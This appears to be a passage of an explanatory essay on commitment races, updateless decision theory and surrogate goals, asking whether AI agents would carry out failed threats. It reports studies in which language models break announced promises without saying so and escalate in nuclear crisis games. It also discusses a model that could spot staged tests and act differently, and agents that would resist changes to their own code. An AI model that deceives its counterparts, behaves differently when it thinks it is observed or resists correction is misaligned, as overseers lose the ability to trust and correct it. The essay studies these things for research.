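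Agents can collide in this way even if they see each other's commitments, if they see them only after a delay. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each learns only afterwards what the other has done. Each could instead demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand, but an agent known to back down in that case invites others to demand more, so each has a reason to keep its commitment unconditional.

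### What an updateless agent can afford to learn

Some defenders of UDT deny that updateless agents would race to commit first. They argue that an agent who calculates her decision is only discovering what it was always going to be, so it doesn't matter who finishes first. They add that agents would race only if knowing about each other's commitments made them worse off, and Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant.

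The critic he was answering replied that the problem remains, because an updateless agent must still decide what she will let her acts depend on. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and pays $10,000 to people it expects would have paid if the digit is even. An agent who doesn't know the digit should adopt a policy of paying. If she works out that it is odd and then refuses, she has the same problem as someone who refuses after seeing tails.

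But the digit might be useful elsewhere, such as in a quiz. She would do best to use it there and ignore it when she meets Omega. She can plan this if she foresees both situations, but usually she can't foresee everything a piece of knowledge might affect.

Learning about an opponent involves the same trade-off. In Chicken, a driver who finds out what the other will do and swerves when necessary never crashes, but anyone who knows this about her will drive straight at her. A driver who ignores what the other does can't be exploited in this way, but she may crash. She can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use, because other people can exploit that decision if it depends on what she has learned, and if it doesn't, she might as well have made it in ignorance.

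A UDT agent resolves the trade-off using whatever prior she has. If she thinks most drivers are cautious, she will ignore what the other driver does, and if she thinks many are reckless, she will look and swerve. Two drivers can both follow UDT perfectly and still crash, because each may expect the other to be cautious.

The critic also answered the argument that updateless agents only discover their decisions. The racketeer's decision may already follow logically from how he reasons, but he doesn't know what it is until he has finished reasoning. He has a reason to decide early to threaten Alice only if he believes that she will follow his thoughts and respond to them. If he thought about her for longer, he might conclude that she would refuse, and back down. He can get ahead of her by thinking less, but he then risks choosing a worse policy.

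One suggested compromise is that agents ignore their observations, as UDT requires, but update on the results of calculations. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. They would do badly when Omega uses a digit of pi, but such cases may be rare. The critic doubted that everyone would accept this restriction, because an agent who didn't might be able to exploit those who did.

Other defenders expect that sufficiently intelligent agents would find some way to coordinate. The critic compared this to Go, where becoming more intelligent helps you beat a human player but not an equally improved copy of yourself. More intelligent bargainers would be better at finding agreements, but also at finding ways to get a larger share. This seems right, but it leaves open which ability would grow faster.

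UDT's inventor now doubts whether the theory is on the right track, and he lists interactions between agents with different decision theories as one of its open problems. Suppose nine tenths of a population are updateless and the rest follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. They meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

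The updateless agents would each get 1 if they all defected. If they all cooperate, they get 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, so cooperating is their better policy. The CDT agents defect and get (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 1) = 4.6. This fits DiGiovanni's more general warning that agents may maximise expected utility by the standards of a theory like UDT without acquiring more resources than agents who follow other theories.

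### Commitments that depend on other commitments

The outcome is easier to work out if agents commit publicly and in a known order. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study irrevocable commitments that can depend on one another. They have in mind smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and that nobody controls after deployment.

Landis and Schwartzbach's model starts with an ordinary game drawn as a tree of moves. Before play begins, the players commit one after another by removing some of their own later moves from the tree. Players who commit early can make their choice of which moves to remove depend on what later players commit to. Backward induction then determines the outcome. They call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting the players make these commitments, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged.

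In one of their examples, one player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over, after which the other player can trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because the second would never choose annihilation. If the second player can commit to triggering annihilation unless he gets the coin, the first hands it over, so the game is not resilient.

Landis and Schwartzbach also give an exact condition for what the player who commits first can force in a two-player game. Let *A* be the set of outcomes he would like to force and *B* the set he can use as threats. If *x*₂ and *y*₂ are the other player's payoffs from outcomes *x* and *y*, he can force every outcome in

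threaten(*A*, *B*) = {*x* ∈ *A* : *y*₂ < *x*₂ for some *y* ∈ *B*}

He can force any outcome in *A* if he can threaten the other player with something she would like even less. The condition doesn't depend on his own payoff from carrying out the threat, which is what Schelling and Slantchev would expect.

In Alice's shop, whoever commits first prevails. If the racketeer first commits to smashing her windows unless she pays, regardless of what she commits to later, she does best to pay. But if Alice has already committed to refusing regardless of any later commitment he makes, his best option is to leave her alone.

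A player can also threaten another player for having a particular policy. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy who can read the letter and has already committed to attack if it orders retaliation. An order to retaliate would then cause the attack it was meant to prevent, and a letter forbidding retaliation would leave Britain defenceless. If Britain could commit first, it could promise to renounce retaliation if its enemies did the same, and to attack them otherwise. Its enemies would do best to agree, so nobody would attack.

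Landis and Schwartzbach prove that deciding whether a game is resilient is computationally intractable in general, although there is an efficient method for two players who can see every move. They also prove that if a game is resilient when some number of players can commit, it is resilient when fewer can. So once some players can use commitments to change the result, giving one more player the final commitment won't make the game resilient again.

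The order of commitment affects whether a third party can protect the target of a threat. Suppose Alice's brother threatens to retaliate against the racketeer, though retaliating would leave him worse off. If he can commit to this before the racketeer commits, he may prevent the racketeer's threat. If he commits last, he already knows whether he would have to retaliate, and he won't choose to do so when it would leave him worse off. The racketeer can foresee this and ignore him.

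Some games can be designed to be resilient. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two smart contracts that hold a buyer's money until a seller delivers. In one, the seller can commit to withholding the goods unless the buyer falsely claims that they never arrived, which makes the buyer lose a deposit. The seller gains nothing by this, so the attack assumes some malice. In the other, an arbitrator settles disputes and might wrongly find against the seller, so the seller has no reason to provoke a dispute.

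We can't infer from their results what two updateless agents would do, because the model requires an order of commitments and UDT doesn't specify one. Each agent chooses a policy while predicting the other, and both may believe they commit first.

### Is the race easy to avoid?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that game theory can't settle which agent commits first, but that perhaps neither needs to hurry. An agent loses her advantage only when she learns what the other has committed to, so she can avoid looking, think for as long as she likes, and then commit to a moderate demand.

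In the post's example, two sides divide a pie. If both commit to taking 49%, they have no conflict. If both demand 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. Without the further punishment, an agent could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% from anyone who asked for only 30% and still keep 49% against anyone else.

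This works well when the demands overlap only slightly. If both sides demand *d*% and follow the same rule, each gets 200 − 3*d*, as long as this is above zero.

| Both sides demand | Each ends up with | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

The solution therefore requires both sides to have nearly the same idea of a fair share already, which Kokotajlo's two agents didn't have.

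Within days, the post's author found what he called a "potentially fatal flaw". Suppose an agent meets a "rock with an ultimatum", someone who has irrevocably bound himself to an unfair demand. She might adopt a rule of yielding only to rocks who bound themselves without realising that she would yield. The rule seems sensible because it can't encourage anyone to become a rock, since it excludes everyone who does so in response to it. But if many agents adopt it, people who bind themselves without thinking will do best, which restarts the race to bind oneself.

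A commenter answered that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If bargainers often turned themselves into rocks and hid it, others would come to suspect every rock and refuse them all. Samin gave similar advice about boulders deliberately rolled at a driver. The answer works only if bargainers consider how likely refusal is before becoming rocks. The post's author thought that even a simple agent might do so, if its reasoning shared some steps with that of those who would refuse. He was no longer sure that the race would end fairly, but still thought that graded punishment could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

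A racketeer who carries out his threat against Alice needn't be irrational or spiteful either. He may have adopted his policy when he had good reason to expect most shopkeepers to pay. Following Yudkowsky's advice to be like a rock protects Alice from people who respond to her policy, but this racketeer sticks to his own policy regardless of hers.

### Revising the prior

A bad prior does less damage if the agent can correct it. According to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, UDT works well in well-defined problems that had a high probability under the prior, but an agent who follows it doesn't, in some senses, learn. Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent should revise her prior when she thinks of a possibility she had never considered, then follow the policy she would have chosen at the outset with the revised prior.

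Their example is a game of Chicken against a driver who predicts what Alice will do. She loses 1 if she swerves when he drives straight, and 10 if they crash. A normal predictor drives straight only if he expects her to swerve, whereas a crazy one always drives straight. If she thinks he is crazy with probability *p*, she loses 10*p* on average by never swerving, and 1 by swerving when he drives straight. If *p* is below a tenth, she should therefore never swerve.

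Now suppose it has never occurred to her that he might be crazy. She adopts a policy of never swerving, expecting him to swerve, but then sees him driving straight at her. A closed-minded agent would keep going. An open-minded agent would realise that he might be crazy and ask what probability she should have given that possibility before the game. If her answer is a half, she would swerve.

Alice could use the same method if she found that Bob had taken her bicycle while sleepwalking. Macé and colleagues leave open how she should set the revised prior, but suggest she might have general principles for setting priors and apply them again whenever she thinks of something new.

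But others can take advantage of an open-minded agent. A normal predictor who knows how she thinks can drive straight at her, so that she wonders whether he is crazy and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always follow the policy that looks best under the revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow that policy and accept the risk. This seems reasonable when a mistake could be fatal, but it gives up some of the protection that made updatelessness attractive.

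### Delaying commitments

Another proposal, the Boomerang protocol, would give agents time to withdraw commitments that turn out to conflict. Agents would make commitments on a shared platform, such as a blockchain, and each commitment would become binding only after a fixed period.

Suppose that in Chicken each driver loses 100 in a crash, but if only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. During the waiting period, each decides whether to withdraw and submits the decision in a scrambled form, which fixes it without revealing it to the other. Only Bob may let his decision depend on hers, because he committed later. He can therefore choose to withdraw if she doesn't, in which case he loses 20 but they don't crash.

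Another rule lets them bargain. Bob might offer to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1, if she agrees to stop too. She would gain 11 and he would lose only 1.

The protocol wouldn't stop Bob from refusing to withdraw in the hope of frightening Alice. It also works only if agents can't bind themselves faster elsewhere, which its proponent regards as the hardest part. A more basic problem is that updateless agents don't need a platform to commit. Alice would refuse the racketeer because of the way she reasons, and a waiting period for contracts can't delay a disposition that other people have already predicted.

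### Making collisions less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends such changes because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. They make the same demands but arrange for less damage if neither side gives way. For example, two powers might agree to simulate a war and abide by the result. If one of them had planned to set off a doomsday device when talks failed, the two powers might agree to fight without it.

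A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. The target comes to care about something that didn't matter before, so that threateners will aim at that instead. Suppose Alice makes herself care about a worthless china dog slightly more than she cares about her windows, and smashing the dog would cost the racketeer 19 instead of 20. If she yields to 80% of threats in either case, the averages for each threat are:

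| What he threatens to smash | Racketeer | Alice, by her original values |
|---|---|---|
| The windows | 4 | −28 |
| The dog | 4.2 | −8 |

He prefers to threaten the dog because he loses slightly less that way. She gives in just as often, but when she refuses she loses nothing that she originally cared about. However, the change makes threats slightly more attractive, since he now needs only about a 65.5% chance that she yields, down from 66.7%.

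Alice must not resist threats more often just because she now has less to lose. If she yielded to fewer than about 79% of threats against the dog, the racketeer would do better to threaten the windows. He would therefore want to know that her surrogate goal hadn't changed how readily she gave in.

The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two precise versions of this requirement. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands she would make if the other party refused to take part in the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence requires her to make the same demands she would make if she knew before setting them that the other party would refuse. Suppose Alice demands 60% of a pie whether or not Bob takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. She meets the first condition but not the second. The Center hasn't settled whether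 the second is necessary.

The parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, which would give them something new to fight over. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each agent would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. In the shop, this would limit Alice's loss to 10. But the result assumes that agents commit independently, can verify what the others would have done in other circumstances, and don't expect those who stay out of the arrangement to bargain harder against those who join. The Center is now trying to weaken these assumptions, and thinks one of the paper's procedures needs reworking because it makes an unconditional offer that others could exploit.

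Safe Pareto improvements do not settle which side prevails. If the racketeer always threatens and Alice always refuses, then with the surrogate goal he loses 19 and she loses nothing she originally cared about, but neither has given way. The Center thinks capable agents would probably adopt such arrangements without being prompted, but might rule them out by committing too hastily to something else. Surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so an agent that rushes to commit to refusing threats could lose the chance to make those threats less harmful.

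## Whether AI systems would reason and act this way

The people who developed UDT and FDT were thinking largely of artificial agents. Dai wrote his rule for an AI's decision algorithm, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) is about how a system smarter than its builders should make decisions. Builders could give an AI agent such a rule on purpose. There is also an argument that they wouldn't have to, because an agent that started with CDT would rewrite itself to follow one.

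### Why a CDT agent would rewrite itself

Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that can edit its own code and knows that someone is about to copy it. The agent will then play a single prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it still follows CDT when they play, both defect and get 1 each. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before being copied, the copy inherits the change, and both cooperate and get 2 each. CDT recommends rewriting because it causes the better result.

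Suppose Alice is an AI agent. Next month Bob will copy her code, use the copy to predict how she would respond to a theft, and then decide whether to steal. As before, he steals with probability 0.9 if she would let it go and 0.1 if she would punish him. Rewriting herself today to punish him raises her average payoff from −90 to −40, so under CDT she should do it. If he steals anyway, the new code carries out the threat at a loss of 300.

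But suppose Bob copied her code last month. Alice finds out today, while she can still rewrite herself and before he has decided whether to steal. Under CDT, nothing she does now can affect what the old copy shows him, so she treats his chance of stealing, *t*, as fixed. Rewriting herself to punish him would lose her 300*t* on average and gain her nothing, so she leaves her code alone. Bob sees from his copy that she would reason this way, and he probably steals. An updateless Alice would rewrite herself in both cases, because she would expect the old copy to reach the same decision as she does.

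Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case called Retro Blackmail. A researcher has an agent's original code and can release a virus. The virus will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he has taken the code but before he decides, the agent can modify itself to refuse. A CDT agent declines to do so. If it is sure that the researcher's copy would decline too, it would even pay $49 million to prevent the change, since it expects to face the demand and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. Likewise, if Alice is certain that Bob will steal, she would pay up to 300 to avoid becoming an agent that punishes him.

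Arbital's *Son of CDT* names the kind of agent that a CDT agent would build. A Son of CDT takes account of only those predictions that its own creation could affect. When a prediction is made is only a rough guide to whether it qualifies. If Bob copied Alice's code last month, her rewriting it now can still deter him if he will check her current code before he steals, but not if he will rely on the old copy, even if he waits a year. A thief could therefore protect himself from a Son of CDT by getting an early version of it and being known to consult nothing else.

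Choosing whole policies doesn't remove this limit. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent could pick the best policy while counting only what the policy causes. Such an agent would refuse ordinary blackmail but still pay in Retro Blackmail. To refuse in both cases, it must assume, as UDT and FDT do, that every run of its decision procedure gives the same output.

Even a very capable CDT agent would have no reason to close the gap, because by CDT's standards it isn't a flaw. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, suggests more generally that a highly capable system could keep a flaw in its decision-making if the flaw rarely mattered in ordinary use. He thinks some such flaws might help people contain a dangerous system. A CDT agent's treatment of old copies seems a good candidate for a lasting flaw, because the agent would resist attempts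 to change it.

The argument therefore somewhat supports the prediction that AI agents would carry out failed threats, but only if they can change their own code or design their successors, and expect to meet predictors. Even these agents would not carry out the threat against every thief.

### What the target has to observe

If Alice is software, Bob can get better evidence of her policy than a human neighbour usually has. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. One of these programs, FairBot, finds its proof before the other program has printed an answer. The other program will still cooperate, because there would be no proof to find if it were going to defect. Bob could use the same method and leave Alice alone if he proved that she would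 punish him. This method suits short programs, but nobody can yet prove much of this kind about a large neural network.

Bob could instead run a copy of Alice through a staged theft. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so he would need to repeat the test many times. He holds back if he thinks the chance of punishment is at least one fifth. If he staged 20 thefts and the copy never punished him, he could be fairly confident that the chance was below one fifth, because an agent that punished a fifth of thefts would leave 20 in a row unpunished only about 1% of the time.

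He would also need her instructions to the model. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to give in to all highly effective threats and to no ineffective ones. Someone who copied the model without the prompt might predict its behaviour badly. The staged theft has to be convincing too. If the model could detect that a theft was staged, it could punish every staged theft and still let the real thief go.

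Past behaviour is harder to interpret. If Alice has punished thieves before, she may have done it to protect her reputation, as a CDT agent would. The most informative cases would be those in which she thought nobody would find out whether she had punished the thief, but Bob is unlikely to know about them unless someone leaks her logs.

If Bob is an AI agent too, he might predict what Alice will do from how closely she resembles him. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) investigates whether signs of similarity lead language models to cooperate. One of its measures is how often two models give the same answers to questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time, so Bob should compare his rate of agreement with Alice to 34%, not zero.

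Bob also needs to know whether Alice can carry out her threat. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines language-model agents that promise things their deployment won't let them deliver. For instance, an agent may no longer be running when it has to act. If Alice's program shuts down tonight, her threat to punish Bob tomorrow shouldn't worry him, whatever decision theory she follows.

He learns much less if she just tells him that she reasons updatelessly, because a CDT agent would also gain by saying so, since that might deter him. Suppose one agent in ten is updateless and would punish him, while the rest follow CDT and wouldn't. If all of them claim to be updateless, he still thinks there is only a 10% chance of punishment, and he steals. The claim would raise his estimate to a fifth, enough to deter him, only if no more than about 44% of the CDT agents made it. But then the other CDT agents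 would have a reason to make it too, since it would protect them.

### What language models say about decision theory

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do or what a predictor has foreseen. They found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the dataset, now called DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes. One question asks whether someone about to face the transparent Newcomb problem should buy and wear a sleep mask.

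The attitude score measures how often a model's answers match evidential decision theory. An evidential agent takes one box in the original Newcomb problem, but it refuses to pay Omega after tails, and it would let Bob go once he had stolen. So a high score is poor evidence that a model would carry out a failed threat.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* informally tested seven models current in early 2026 for signs of FDT. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate probability puzzle.) All seven models took one box. Asked about the smoking lesion, six said they would smoke and one declined to answer. An FDT agent would take one box and smoke, whereas a simple evidential agent wouldn't smoke.

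Before the question about the lesion, the test had cut the prize in the second box from $1,000,000 to $1,001, and DeepSeek and Kimi had switched to taking both boxes. The post treated switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle. But with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010, so FDT recommends switching too. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok calculated roughly the same averages as DeepSeek and still took one box.

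In 100 trials each, two more recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, named FDT as the correct theory every time. They may have reached this view by reasoning, or they may be repeating one common in the online discussions they learned from.

Further training can change such answers. In one experiment, the model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, and the experimenters reinforced the runs that scored above their group's average. Defecting scored one point more than cooperating, whatever share of the group cooperated, so the training favoured defection. Afterwards the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory, even in abstract discussion.

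Training on failed threats could have a similar effect. If every training episode began just after the theft, the AI would score −100 for letting Bob go and −400 for punishing him, so training would reinforce letting him go. If episodes began before the theft, and Bob adjusted to how the AI would respond, a policy of punishing would average −40 and a policy of letting him go −90, so training would reinforce punishing. How an AI system treats failed threats may therefore depend on when its training episodes start and whether its opponents can predict its response.

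### What language models do

No published experiment seems to have required a language model to give something up in a counterfactual mugging, but some experiments compare what models announce with what they do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had nine leading models publicly announce their moves in six games, each played once. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise.

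*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues 2026) followed three models over ten rounds of six games, and recorded a private plan, a public announcement and an act in every round. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the announcements that models broke already contradicted their private plans, so Bob would have learned much more from reading the plan than from hearing the announcement. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another, and some models treated announcements as binding while others did not. However, the models were announcing what they would do next, not making threats that depended on what another player did.

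Crisis games resemble deterrence more closely. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides declared what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had declared on 72–75% of turns, and Gemini on 50%.

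These percentages don't show how often the models carried out their threats, because a declaration covered only the current turn and needn't have been conditional. Payne also breaks down Claude's turns by level of escalation. At the highest level, 60% of its acts went further than it had declared, 40% matched and none fell short. But he appears to sort the turns by what Claude did, so a turn in which it backed out of a severe threat and did something mild would count at the lowest level, where 13% of acts fell short.

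In one game, GPT-5.2 did less than it declared on one turn and exactly what it declared on the next. Payne scores acts on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. On the second-last turn, the model declared an act scored 350 but took one scored 80. On the last turn, it declared and chose an act scored 725, which the simulation's random accidents then raised to 1,000.

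Attempts to frighten the other side usually failed in these games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 acts at the nuclear level. But a model whose threat had failed still had ordinary reasons to carry it out. In one game, Claude escalated sharply because otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". A CDT agent concerned about its reputation could have the same reason. Even a last-turn strike could win the game. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline.

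In other experiments, models could give up some of their own payoff to punish another player, but they made no threat beforehand. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had models respond to offers in the ultimatum game. Choices differed between models but were predictable from the size of the stake and whether the other player was a human or an AI. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses games in which a model can punish another player for how that player treated the model or a third party.

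In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models could pay to punish other group members after seeing how much each had contributed to a common fund. They tended to punish members who had contributed more, and contributions were slightly lower when models could punish. They weren't retaliating either, since the correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. A model that pays to punish may therefore not be following a deterrent policy.

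### An experiment on failed threats

None of these experiments isolates the case where a threat has failed and the threatener has nothing left to gain by carrying it out. To do that, experimenters could put a model in Alice's place, with the payoffs of the original game, and tell it to get as many points as it can. A program would play Bob. Out of every ten Bobs, one would always steal, one would never steal, and eight would steal only if they predicted that the model would not punish them. The model would know all this when it decided whether to make its threat. After a theft, the experimenters would tell it truthfully that this was the last move, that no other player would learn what it did, and that it would keep no memory of the game. It would then choose whether to give up 300 points to punish Bob.

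The rate of punishment wouldn't mean much without comparisons, since the model might be imitating human revenge. The experimenters could vary when Bob gathered his evidence, and give the model one chance to write binding instructions for its later self. They could also include strangers who steal without predicting anything. If punishment costs 300, the different kinds of agent would respond as follows:

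| Who steals | CDT agent with no chance to bind itself | CDT agent that had the chance | Vengeful CDT agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, using evidence from after the chance | Lets it go | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| Bob, using evidence from before the chance | Lets it go | Lets it go | Punishes | Punishes |
| A stranger who predicts nothing | Lets it go | Lets it go | Punishes | Lets it go |

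As another check, the experimenters could raise the cost of punishment above 800, because an updateless agent should then let Bob go as well. They could also ask the model in separate runs what it would do, and compare its answers with what it does.

Bob could base his predictions on the model's behaviour in other games. He shouldn't run the model through the same theft, because it might then suspect that it was the simulated copy, which could give it a reason to punish him even under CDT. If Bob predicts well, a model that punishes theft is robbed in only one game in ten, so the experiment would need about 2,000 games to observe 200 failed threats, enough to estimate the rate of punishment to within about seven percentage points.

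Points may matter little to a language model, so giving up 300 of them may not be much of a loss. A better test would make punishing Bob use up something the model needs, such as part of its computing budget for finishing a task.
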